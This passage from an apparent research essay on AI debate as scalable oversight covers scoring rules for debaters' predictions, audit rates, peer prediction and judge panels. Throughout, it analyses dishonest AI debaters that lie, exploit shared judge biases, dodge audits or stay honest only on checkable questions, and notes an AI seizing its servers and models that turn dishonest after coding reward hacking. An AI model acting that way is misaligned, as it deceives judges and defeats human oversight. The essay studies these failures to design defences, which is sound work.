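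Anyone who can see both models can make this calculation, and then it doesn't matter who saw which data first. If you can't see how a theorist built a model, a successful prediction is useful evidence that the theorist didn't overfit it. A lay judge can rarely tell whether a debater has bent an explanation to fit the facts, so Mill's "ignorant vulgar" have a better reason than experts to care about predictions.

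### Scoring the commitments

An AI debate could use predictions as follows:

1. The protocol lists results that neither debater has seen.
2. Each debater writes down the probability of each result if its own answer is true, without seeing the other's figures.
3. The protocol locks both lists.
4. Somebody with no stake in the debate reveals the results.
5. A fixed formula scores the probabilities, and the debater with the worse score pays the other the difference.

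The formula has to reward debaters for stating what they believe. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, would encourage them to exaggerate. A debater who believed that "yes" was 80% likely would expect an average penalty of 0.32 for saying 80% and only 0.20 for saying 100%.

The Brier score avoids this by squaring the distance. If a debater believes the probability is p and states q, the average penalty is

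(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The debater can't change the second part, and the first part is smallest when q equals p. A debater who is 80% confident should expect an average penalty of 0.16 for saying 80% and 0.20 for saying 100%.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the debater gave to whatever happened. On average it comes to

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is also highest when q equals p. It suits a debate better, because the difference between two debaters' scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their forecasts, and the judge can use that directly. Its drawback is an infinite penalty for a debater who gives 0% to something that happens, so a practical version might allow only figures from 1% to 99%.

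Rewarding debaters by the difference between their scores matters as much as the scoring formula. If the higher score on a single question won, a debater that saw or guessed its opponent's forecast of 80% could say 81% and win four times in five, even if 80% was the correct probability.

Suppose the debaters disagree about whether a drug lowers blood pressure. A hospital has unpublished records of pairs of similar patients, one taking the drug and one a placebo, and each result is whether the patient on the drug had the lower reading. Bob says the drug does nothing, so he should expect either patient to have the lower reading equally often and state 50%. Alice, the honest debater, states 80%, and she is right. A "yes" is then 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, times as probable under her answer as under his, and a "no" is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, times as probable. Her average gain per pair is

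0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4) ≈ 0.19 nats,

where a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm. A likelihood ratio of 20 is ln(20), or about 3 nats, so Alice needs about 16 results to reach it. That would bring a one-in-twenty claim to slightly better than even odds.

Luck makes a large difference with so few results. If 13 of the 16 are "yes", the ratio is 29, but if 12 are, it is only 7. Alice has about a 60% chance of reaching a ratio of 20 after 16 results and an 87% chance after 30. If the drug were weaker, with a true figure of 55%, and Alice predicted that figure, she would need about 600 results. The calculation also assumes that the results are independent, which they wouldn't be if one nurse took all the readings and knew who was taking the drug.

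### When both debaters predict the same thing

Bob may know that the drug works. The scoring rule rewards him for stating his real belief, so he can state 80% too. If he and Alice are copies of the same model, he can probably guess her figure even though the lists are secret. Their scores then tie, and the results don't help the judge, however surprising they are.

Before physicists accepted Einstein's special theory of relativity, they thought it made the same prediction as Hendrik Lorentz's rival theory about how an electron's mass grows with its speed. Brush suggests that this is why testing the prediction had little effect. Some philosophers therefore count a prediction as new only if the best rival theory doesn't imply it. By that standard, the drift in Mercury's orbit was a new prediction of general relativity, although astronomers had known about it for more than fifty years.

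A judge with no medical knowledge can ask Bob why, if the drug does nothing as he claims, the patients taking it would have lower readings 80% of the time. Bob must either state 50% and lose points, or state 80% and contradict himself.

Bob could defend his position by adding an assumption. He might say that patients recognised the drug by its side effects and felt reassured and relaxed, which lowered their blood pressure. Some chemists once thought that burning substances release a material called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gain weight as they burn, they proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. Karl Popper objected to such assumptions when they imply nothing testable beyond the fact they were invented to explain. The protocol could therefore add Bob's assumption to his commitments and test it against the next set of results. If he is right, the drug should make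 no difference among patients who had no side effects, while Alice would expect it to work for them too.

This works when each answer has clear consequences. An answer only loosely connected to observations, like the theories of consciousness, lets its defender keep adding assumptions. Brush (2010) notes in *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution* that some other hypothesis might have produced the same prediction, so even a prediction that only Alice made can succeed for a reason neither debater has thought of.

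### Results the debaters already know

Fresnel couldn't have read about the bright spot beforehand, but a language model has probably read about every famous result in science up to its training cut-off date. If you ask a model to "predict" the result of the 1919 eclipse observations, it will usually recall the answer. Researchers call this problem temporal leakage. A dishonest debater that remembered a result could invent a reason why its answer implied that result.

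A likelihood ratio of 20 from successful predictions falls to about 7 if there is a 10% chance that the debaters already knew the results, because a liar who knew them could have made the same predictions.

Telling the model to ignore what it learned later doesn't solve this, because models can't reliably judge whether a piece of their knowledge dates from before or after a given day (*All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, 2026). That paper instead proposes splitting the model's reasoning into single claims, dating each one and letting only verified claims into the forecast. *TEMPO* (2026) lists other partial remedies, such as removing knowledge from a model or training one only on text written before a certain date, and proposes training the model to use only evidence from before the date in question. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) estimates how much leakage has inflated a model's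 score and subtracts that amount. This helps measure a model's average skill, but it can't show whether a debater recalled a particular result.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that outcomes can also leak through the choice of questions. If a company closes in 2024, someone who later writes test questions from news reports is unlikely to ask about its 2025 results, so a question about a company's 2025 results suggests that the company survived. Search engines can leak outcomes too. A search limited to dates before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 still found an article about how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of what happened that day.

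A developer has three ways to find results that the debaters probably haven't seen. One is to use unpublished data, like the hospital records in the example, which can settle a debate within minutes. But somebody may have described the data in a talk or an online summary, and the people who hold it may care which answer wins.

Results published after the training cut-off are easier to find, but they are safe to use only if the debaters can't search the web and the developer knows the cut-off date. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* treats that date as uncertain even for a deployed model. Each new model also makes some of these results unusable.

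*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) avoided the problem by using events that hadn't happened yet. Before each of the 104 matches, four AI systems searched for evidence and committed to probabilities for a win, a draw or a loss. All the matches took place after the models' training cut-offs. No published experiment seems to have used commitments like these inside an AI debate, and this one is about the closest.

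The most secure method is to generate new data after the debaters commit to their predictions. If they disagree about a calculation, a trusted machine can choose fresh random inputs and run both programs within seconds, but a dispute about a drug requires a new trial. A developer could also ask about future events and reward the debaters when the results come in, though the judge would need another basis for a verdict until then.

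### How well AI systems forecast

In 2023, GPT-4 did no better on a set of real forecasting questions than always saying 50%, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). *Foresight Arena* also reports later scores from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, had an average Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better). The public scored about 0.121, and the best models of 2024 scored 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast and 0.136 when they couldn't.

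AI systems have improved quickly since then. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters still beat AI systems and projected that they would until mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the gap had probably closed (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Some of the strongest systems combine several companies' models and have them debate the answer.

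Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the Institute compared current AI systems with superforecasters' answers from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake, but the objection is fair. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes the tournaments as closer to exhibitions than to strict contests, though it now considers AI systems close to skilled humans.

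Forecasters on ForecastBench may also earn part of their score by copying market prices. The test includes questions from prediction markets and, as Dominus (2026) points out in a forum post, gives forecasters the market price. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse than that price, and none reliably did better. A debater could copy a public forecast and score well without knowing anything about the dispute, so the protocol should use results for which no public forecast exists.

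Most forecasting tests are about whether something will happen, but a debater also has to say how likely a result would be if its answer were true. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like this when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters.

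An honest debater that is right about the drug but overconfident about the results can lose its advantage. If the true figure is 80% and Alice says 95%, she needs about 57 results instead of 16 to reach a likelihood ratio of 20. If she says 98%, she loses on average to Bob, who knows nothing and says 50%.

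## Checking some verdicts later or at random

If no hospital has unpublished records about the drug, Alice and Bob's dispute may need a new trial, which could take a year and cost millions. A developer can't pay for a trial in every debate. But it can leave some verdicts open until a result arrives, or run trials for a few disputes picked at random, so that a liar never knows beforehand whether somebody will check.

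### Leaving the verdict open

In the holiday debate, Irving and colleagues would let Alice win if she can justify answering that she doesn't know, for instance because Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob has to name an advantage of Bali that she can't offset with an advantage of Alaska.

Such a plea could easily become the best way to win, because a clever debater can find a reason to doubt almost anything, and a judge who knows little will find many of these reasons plausible.

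Language models currently tend not to say that a question is open. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, do badly on questions that have no answer. Carro and colleagues told their debaters never to concede or abandon their assigned side, so no debater in that study was allowed to tell the judge that a question was open. Training could quickly reverse this tendency if it strongly rewarded models for calling a question open.

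The developer can remove much of the danger by making Alice express her plea as a probability. She says that the answer is yes with probability 50% instead of saying that nobody knows. Bob states his own figure, and the protocol locks both until a result comes in, then gives each debater their own logarithmic score minus the other's. If Bob says 90% and claims like this turn out true nine times in ten, he gains 0.37 nats on average and Alice loses the same amount. If they turn out true only half the time, he loses 0.51. Alice then gains from her plea only when the ignorance is real, but somebody has to find out the answer in at least some of the debates.

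### How often to check

Train companies inspect only some tickets and set the fine high enough that fare dodgers lose money on average. A developer can likewise check only some debates and penalize lying heavily enough that it lowers a debater's average reward.

Let g be what a liar gains from a win that nobody checks, and L what it loses when a check exposes the lie. The developer checks each verdict with probability a, and a check is right with probability r. Assume the worst about the judge, so that the liar wins every unchecked debate, and assume that an honest debater gets nothing. The liar loses L with probability ar and keeps g the rest of the time, so lying pays on average

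(1 − ar)g − arL = g − ar(g + L).

Lying stops paying when

a > g / (r(g + L)).

With g = 1, L = 9 and r = 0.8, the threshold is 12.5%. If each check costs $10,000, checking 12.5% of a thousand verdicts costs $1.25 million, compared with $10 million for checking all of them.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) sets up the same calculation for AI agents that must justify their proposals, and adds the cost of preparing each report. If an honest case takes more work than a false one, the developer has to check more often. (The paper's final inequality has the signs of these two costs the wrong way round.)

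The value of r depends on the people doing the check as well as the method. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates how often a check passes a false claim from how often people do the check incorrectly. If a check exposes 90% of false claims when done properly, and people do it properly 89% of the time, r is about 0.8.

Wrong checks also hurt honest debaters, which the calculation above leaves out. When r is 0.8, one check in five goes against the truth. At an audit rate of 12.5%, an honest debater therefore loses 9 points in one debate out of 40, or 0.225 points per debate on average. The liar breaks even at that rate, so lying is still the better choice. Honesty comes out ahead only when

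a > g / (rg + (2r − 1)L),

which is 16.1% in this example. The correction matters most when the checks are poor. For a check that is right half the time, the simpler formula gives an audit rate of 20%, even though such a check is no better than a coin toss. The corrected formula gives 200%, so no amount of checking would be enough.

A developer can protect honest debaters by running a second, independent check before penalising anyone. Both checks go against an honest debater in one audit out of 25. The required audit rate barely changes, at 16.6%, but the honest debater's average loss falls from 0.29 points per debate to 0.06. This takes about 20 checks per 100 honest debates. The protection fails if both checks share a flaw, such as the same faulty laboratory method.

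### Making rare penalties work

Larger penalties allow the developer to check less often, at least on paper:

| Loss when caught (L) | Audit rate, ignoring wrong checks | Audit rate, counting wrong checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 71.4% |
| 9 | 12.5% | 16.1% |
| 99 | 1.3% | 1.7% |

A heavy penalty also discourages risk-taking. Irving and colleagues point out that a debater who is behind in a win-or-lose game has a reason to take risks, perhaps by lying.

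But a penalty affects a language model only through the training update, and some common training methods rescale rewards before that update. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one of them, Group Relative Policy Optimization. This method samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary.

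Suppose a group contains four honest answers with a reward of 0 and four lies with a reward of 1. After rescaling, the lies get +1 and the honest answers get −1. If the developer checks the question and subtracts 9 points from each lie, these values swap, and a 9,000-point penalty would have the same effect. Training therefore reinforces lying unless checks expose it more than half the time, which takes an audit rate above 62.5% when r is 0.8. A developer who relies on rare, heavy penalties has to use a method that only subtracts the average, or rescale over thousands of debates at once.

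Debaters also learn slowly from rare penalties. With L = 99 and the audit rate in the table's last column, the developer exposes about one lie in 75. If debaters tell a particular kind of lie in one debate out of 1,000, the developer will punish it about once every 75,000 debates, or about once every 7,800 with L = 9. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model that almost never produces the rewarded answer gets no signal to learn from. A debater that lies about every question of a certain type might rarely produce the honest argument that would earn a higher reward.

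The threshold also assumes that debaters can't influence which verdicts the developer checks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied what happens when such influence is possible. They asked language models which parts of a question, such as a job candidate's punctuality or race, had influenced their answers. They could test any such claim by changing that part of the question and seeing whether the answer changed, but had the budget to test only some claims.

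If a developer tests only the parts that a model calls most important, the model does best by reporting that nothing mattered, because then there are no tests. The tests are noisy, so each one lowers the model's score on average even if its report was accurate. A bonus for reporting more influences makes the model exaggerate irrelevant ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the developer can fix this by choosing a small share of the tests without regard to the report. When they explained the payoffs to five commercial models, the models switched almost completely between hiding and reporting influences as the audit rule changed.

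A developer who audited only the verdicts that left the judge unsure would make the same mistake, since a liar could avoid an audit by making the judge confident. So after the debates have ended, the developer should choose some verdicts to audit at random from all of them. It can also audit more often where a debater would gain more from lying. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies audit probabilities that vary with what an agent reports, since some false reports benefit the agent more than others.

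### Paying when the truth arrives

Some results arrive without the developer paying for them. A company may publish its own trial of the drug next year. The developer can store the transcript and the debaters' commitments, then reward the debaters when the result comes out. The reward doesn't have to be prompt, as it might for a person, because it is only an update to the model. But the developer may have replaced that model by then, and the update would train its successor on arguments the successor might never make.

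The protocol also needs a rule for what will count as a result, set before the result comes. A protocol that promised to settle the 1920 debate about spiral nebulae a year later would have relied on van Maanen's measurements and rewarded the wrong side.

Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, don't rely on a judge because they pay out according to an outside record. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses their questions to score AI systems for this reason. But people can disagree about what the record means. Polymarket, a large prediction market, settles such disputes by a vote run through a separate system called UMA. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) counted 558 disputes and warned that bias and manipulation could affect the votes. When a vote stands in for the truth, a debater can win by predicting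 how people will vote.

### Betting on replications

Most scientific claims have no set date when the answer will be announced. *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* suggests betting on the result of a specific experiment instead. In 2015 Anna Dreber and colleagues used markets to forecast whether published psychology findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Each contract paid out if the replication succeeded, so its price was roughly the probability traders gave to success.

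Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled four such projects covering 103 findings. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports that the markets forecast 76 of 104 outcomes correctly, or 73%, compared with 66% for surveys. This is much better than guessing, since only about half of the findings in large replication projects replicate. But if the markets are equally accurate for findings that replicate and findings that don't, a forecast has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, which is far too low for it to replace the replication itself.

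A market can still help to decide where to spend money on checks. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* describes a project in which a market chose which studies researchers would repeat. A developer might also get most of the benefit from a simple survey. In a large American forecasting programme, market and survey forecasts had a correlation of 0.935, according to *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*

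All these projects treat the result of a repeated experiment as the truth, but the repeat can contain the same mistake as the original. A debater who wrongly blamed lung cancer on Fisher's proposed gene instead of smoking could still have won a bet that every smoking survey would replicate.

### When no result will come

The organisers of a 2019 replication market paid traders according to the final prices because the replications were taking so long. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the traders had expected an ordinary market, so their forecasts don't show how people behave when they know the price will decide who gets paid. It describes a market that pays traders according to its own prices as a bubble, with nothing outside it to anchor the price.

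Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that avoids some of these problems:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. The last forecast stands in for the truth.
4. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast came to the last one, compared with the forecast just before theirs.
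5. The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead.

The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecast and so should know the most. The flat fee counters an incentive to exaggerate. Under the logarithmic score, if you and the last forecaster both say 60%, you lose 0.67 nats. If you say 90% and push the last forecaster to 85%, you lose only 0.43. With enough independent forecasters between you and the last one, your exaggeration has almost no effect on the final forecast.

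Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. If everybody repeats the same forecast, nobody earns anything, because nobody improves on the forecast before. But their proof assumes that forecasters reason perfectly, start from the same beliefs and have independent information once the truth is fixed. Copies of one language model have learned from the same text, so their information is not independent in this way. A market among geologists in 1930 would have rewarded those who rejected continental drift.

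*Evidence Markets* (2026) describes a market that also pays participants for submitting evidence, which can settle the market if no outside event does. This is closer to a debate, and a dishonest participant could distort it in the same way, by submitting only the evidence that favours one side.

Peer prediction needs even less, because it pays people for answers that help to predict other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. One model answers a question, and a small model, called the expert, estimates how probable another model's answer is before and after seeing the first. The first model's score is

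ln P(second answer | first answer) − ln P(second answer).

The score is 0.69 if the first answer raises the expert's estimate from 30% to 60%, and −0.69 if it lowers the estimate to 15%. The idea is that a model that has solved a problem can often guess where a weaker one will go wrong, but not the other way round.

Qiu and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, and most of the lost accuracy came back. The scoring used an expert model about a sixtieth of Llama's size. This worked better than asking a model 50 times larger than the expert to judge the answers directly.

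Across topics, the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. In one test with four models, the dishonest models outscored the honest ones when they made up at least half the group. In a debate between one honest and one dishonest debater, exactly half the participants are dishonest. Honest answers usually kept their advantage when the expert was much smaller, and Qiu and colleagues report that the method often works with only two participants. Their theorems don't cover models that collude.

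Other models' answers stand in for the truth here, so a mistake that all the models have learned would earn high scores. People can also agree by judging something irrelevant. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who grade each other's essays. If they skip the reading and base every grade on length or spelling, their grades will still match. The paper proves that no scheme that looks only at the students' reports, without knowing in advance what honest reports should look like, can guarantee that honest grading earns the highest reward.

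A teacher can fix this by grading some essays personally. Gao and colleagues compared two ways of paying for the other essays. The teacher has to grade more essays with peer prediction than with a flat payment that ignores what the students wrote. This is because a flat payment makes g zero in the audit formula, so even rare checks are enough if they are right more than half the time. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) gives a way to measure how many such checks a peer-prediction scheme is worth.

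In a debate, the equivalent of a flat payment would be not training on unchecked verdicts, which would discard most of the feedback that makes debate attractive. A developer could instead give those verdicts less weight. Cutting the reward for an unchecked win from 1 to 0.1 lowers the required audit rate from 16.1% to 1.8%, though the rescaling in Group Relative Policy Optimization would undo this as well.

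### Questions that never get a check

Some checks are impossible, such as rerunning a war to see whether a different treaty would have prevented it. Others are too dangerous, such as giving an AI system the chance to take control of its servers to find out whether it would. When a question is about values, the check may be just another person's opinion.

If debaters can't tell which questions are checkable, the developer can compensate for the uncheckable ones by auditing more of the rest. When half the questions are uncheckable, it needs to audit about 32% of the checkable ones instead of 16.1%. But a capable model can probably tell a question about a program's output from one about the world in 2060. It could learn to be honest about the program and merely persuasive about 2060, and the audits would never penalise it.

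There is some evidence that habits learned on one kind of task spread to others. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which AI systems that had learned bad behaviour in coding became dishonest in unrelated settings. Honest habits might spread too, but that study doesn't show it. Qiu and colleagues trained on half their questions and tested on the other half, and the truthfulness they restored carried over to the new questions. But these came from the same 85 subjects, and all had known answers.

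A developer can test whether honesty carries over to unaudited subjects by leaving a whole subject, such as medicine, out of the audits during training and then checking a sample of the medical debates afterwards. If the debaters lie more often about medicine than about audited subjects, honesty hasn't carried over. If they don't, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, because somebody could still check medical questions, and the debaters may have learned to recognise questions that can be checked.

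## Replacing the judges

When nobody can check a judge's verdict, a developer can still replace the judge. Scientific fields do this all the time without planning to, as older members retire and younger ones take their places. The physicist Max Planck thought new truths usually won this way. He wrote in his autobiography that a new truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die" and the next generation grows up with the idea, rather than because it convinces its opponents. This is known as Planck's principle.

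### Do the opponents have to die?

Individual cases both support and contradict Planck's principle. Wilhelm Ostwald accepted atoms at 55, and Harlow Shapley gave up his picture of the universe after reading one letter, but Ronald Fisher died in 1962 still doubting that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Testing the principle requires comparing the ages of many scientists who changed their minds with the ages of those who didn't.

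Charles Darwin shared Planck's expectation. In 1859 he wrote that he didn't expect to convince experienced naturalists and was counting on the young ones. Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) checked this by working out when 67 British scientists accepted that species evolve. The holdouts tended to be older, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation. The geologist Charles Lyell, who was 62 when Darwin's book came out, accepted evolution in print within ten years.

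Peter Messeri (1988) did a similar study of plate tectonics, the theory that vindicated Wegener. He compared earth scientists' ages with when they adopted the theory, and found that older scientists adopted it sooner. One plausible reason is that scientists with secure posts risk less by backing an unpopular idea.

The speed of the change also counts against Planck's claim. If careers last forty years and a profession stays the same size, about a quarter of its members leave in a decade. Geologists went from mostly rejecting the idea that continents move to mostly accepting it in about a decade, so unless the profession was growing very fast, many must have changed their minds.

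The best evidence for Planck is about who does the research. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 leading life scientists who died while still active, and compared their fields with similar ones whose leaders were alive. After a death, the leader's collaborators published much less in the field. People who had never worked with the leader published 8% to 9% more, and these papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. The newcomers also drew on different earlier work. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the field's direction while the leader was alive.

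### A change of belief or a change of who decides

Those 452 deaths changed who was writing the papers, but they don't show that anybody changed their mind or that the newcomers were right. If a survey finds that support for a theory has risen from 20% to 60%, the cause may be scientists changing their minds, new scientists replacing old ones, or both, and these are different kinds of evidence.

Suppose that, once the evidence is in, a committed sceptic accepts a true claim half the time and a false one 5% of the time. Each sceptic's conversion is then evidence for the claim, with a likelihood ratio of 10. A newcomer with no stake might accept a true claim 90% of the time but a fashionable false one 45% of the time, a ratio of only 2. The newcomer's acceptance is therefore weaker evidence, even though the newcomer accepts true claims more often.

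Older scientists also influence what newcomers believe, because they write the textbooks and decide whom to hire. The geologists who entered the profession in 1930 mostly learned that continents don't move. By the late 1960s, young geologists and their teachers had seen the new data from the sea floor.

### A new judge in minutes

A developer can easily replace the judge of an AI debate by recruiting another person or starting another copy of a model. But Planck's opponents were stubborn in large part because they had decades of published work to protect, and a debate judge has none. A debate judge just thinks the true claim sounds wrong, and the next person from the same population probably will too.

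Changing the judge is more useful against debaters who have learned a particular judge's weaknesses. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the judge was the same model throughout, and the critic learned to win by writing at length. A developer could have a second judge, kept out of training, read a sample of the debates. If the training judge increasingly favoured one debater and the second judge did not, that debater would probably have learned to exploit a weakness in the training judge. The comparison would miss any weakness the two judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

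A developer can also ask several judges and take a vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if every judge is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the panel grows. Seven such judges who are each right 60% of the time reach the right majority verdict 71% of the time.

The same arithmetic works in reverse when each judge is right less than half the time, which is the danger with an implausible truth. Seven judges who are each right 40% of the time produce the right majority only 29% of the time. In Carro and colleagues' main experiment, people who started with the false general claim were right 44.4% of the time after one debate, and the rest were right 33 times out of 47, or 70.2%. Independent panels of such people would do as follows:

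| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 7 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 29% | 2% |
| 44.4% (started with the false claim) | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% | 98% |
| 70.2% (started with the true claim) | 79% | 88% | over 99.9% |

A panel of 101 geologists in 1930 would have rejected continental drift more firmly than a panel of seven.

### What panels have done in debates

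Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of panel. Panels of people did best when each vote was weighted by the judge's stated confidence. Their verdicts were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it, compared with 43.1% and 62.5% under a simple majority vote.

Most of that improvement came from the debate, not the voting. For these two tests, Carro and colleagues regrouped judgments from their other experiments, and the individual judges in that pool were already right 61.3% of the time after the debate. So majority voting added about one percentage point and weighting about four. A verdict with 65.3% accuracy has a likelihood ratio of 1.9, which would raise the probability of the one-in-twenty claim to 9%.

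Groups of two to four people were no more accurate after discussing a debate (62.2%) than before (63.0%). Each person had read the debate first, and the groups then talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. When a single person discussed the question with two AI models, each assigned to argue for one of the answers, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

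Carro and colleagues built panels of three or seven AI judges instructed to hold particular beliefs, with one side always in the majority by one. Voting did not significantly improve accuracy, and neither did moving from three judges to seven. When panels of identical models had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop was concentrated in panels where most judges held the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

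The judges were giving way to the majority. In three-judge panels made of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during the discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the minority gave way 53.8% of the time. Minority judges who were right gave way more often (25.8%) than those who were wrong (17.7%), though the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjusting for the judges' confidence.

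Panels did better when Carro and colleagues drew the judges from five different models and gave them different personal backgrounds. The pattern reversed, and minorities with the false belief gave way more often. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. This was the only clear gain from any AI panel, but the cause is unclear because the models and the backgrounds changed together. They also never tested a plain vote among mixed judges.

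*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists weighting by confidence, pooling judgments and discussion among raters as open questions about how to limit systematic human error. This early evidence suggests that weighting helps people slightly, discussion helps only mixed AI panels, and requiring agreement does harm.

### Nine votes that count as two

Condorcet's theorem needs independent errors, and AI judges don't have them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 questions to nine models from seven companies. Each question asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli measured φ, the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is then

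k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

For these nine judges φ was 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding judges could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, which would be expected to happen less than once with independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, a likelihood ratio of roughly 10. That is enough to raise the probability of a claim from 5% to about 34%, whereas nine independent votes would have come close to proving it.

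These questions didn't involve unpopular truths, because Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct even if it was mistaken. When most people are wrong about a question, models that learned from their writing may agree with one another even more.

People were less alike. The same calculation for the human annotators gave between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across Kohli's three sets of questions.

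Replacing a judge with a fresh copy of the same model is close to asking the same judge again. On one of its two tests, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured error correlations between 0.94 and 0.97 for panels made of copies of one Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, seven copies count as about 1.04 independent votes.

### When debaters aim at the shared mistake

In a debate, even 2.2 votes may be an overestimate, because the debaters choose what the judges have to decide. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can steer an argument towards whatever the judge systematically gets wrong. He proposes juries of people as a partial remedy. Juries help if the jurors' mistakes are fairly unrelated, but combining votes can amplify a bias that jurors share.

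Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of errors that many people share. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, jargon, padding and similar devices moved 369 human judges of detective-story debates 8.6 points towards the side using them, whether it was right or wrong. If judges would otherwise be right 55% of the time and the dishonest debater uses these devices, each judge's accuracy drops by 8.6 points to 46.4%, while the accuracy of a majority vote of seven drops by 19 points, from 61% to 42%.

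Carro and colleagues point out that their debaters argued assigned statements, so their panels faced average arguments rather than the worst ones a debater could find. A panel that looks safe in such a test could fail once debaters have learned in training where its members' mistakes overlap.

UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes a weaker assumption than that the judge is reliable. It assumes that people wrongly answer a small share of the small questions at the end of a debate, and that nobody knows which ones. A long argument could tolerate these errors if its conclusion still holds when a few steps are wrong. But the assumption is only safe if the debaters can't find those questions more easily than the developer can.

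### Judges from the past

A more radical way to get judges that make different errors is to train them on different texts. Researchers have begun to train language models only on old texts, mostly for historical research and to study what a model can know. Such a model might also serve as a judge that actually holds the beliefs of its period, which instructing a model to hold them doesn't achieve.

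*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published between 1700 and 1913. Wegener first proposed continental drift in 1912, in German, so the training text should contain a great deal of the geology he contradicted but almost nothing about the dispute that followed.

Luo and colleagues describe several similar models. Talkie-1930 is larger, and its training data ends in 1930. Ranke-4B is a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. TimeCapsuleLLM was trained on texts from 1800 to 1875, mostly from London. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does the same for classical Chinese, with a cutoff in 1840.

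It is hard to keep later material out of a historical model's training data. TimeCapsuleLLM still writes "Digitized by Google", a stamp from the scanned books, and Talkie-1930 could name the American president of 1936. Models also have to be trained to follow instructions, and examples written today would introduce modern ideas. Luo and colleagues therefore accepted a training answer only if nearly all its words came from a passage published before 1914. To test their model, they measured the probability it assigned to descriptions of 2,344 dated events. It assigned lower probabilities to events after 1913, whereas a modern model assigned about equal probabilities to events of every period.

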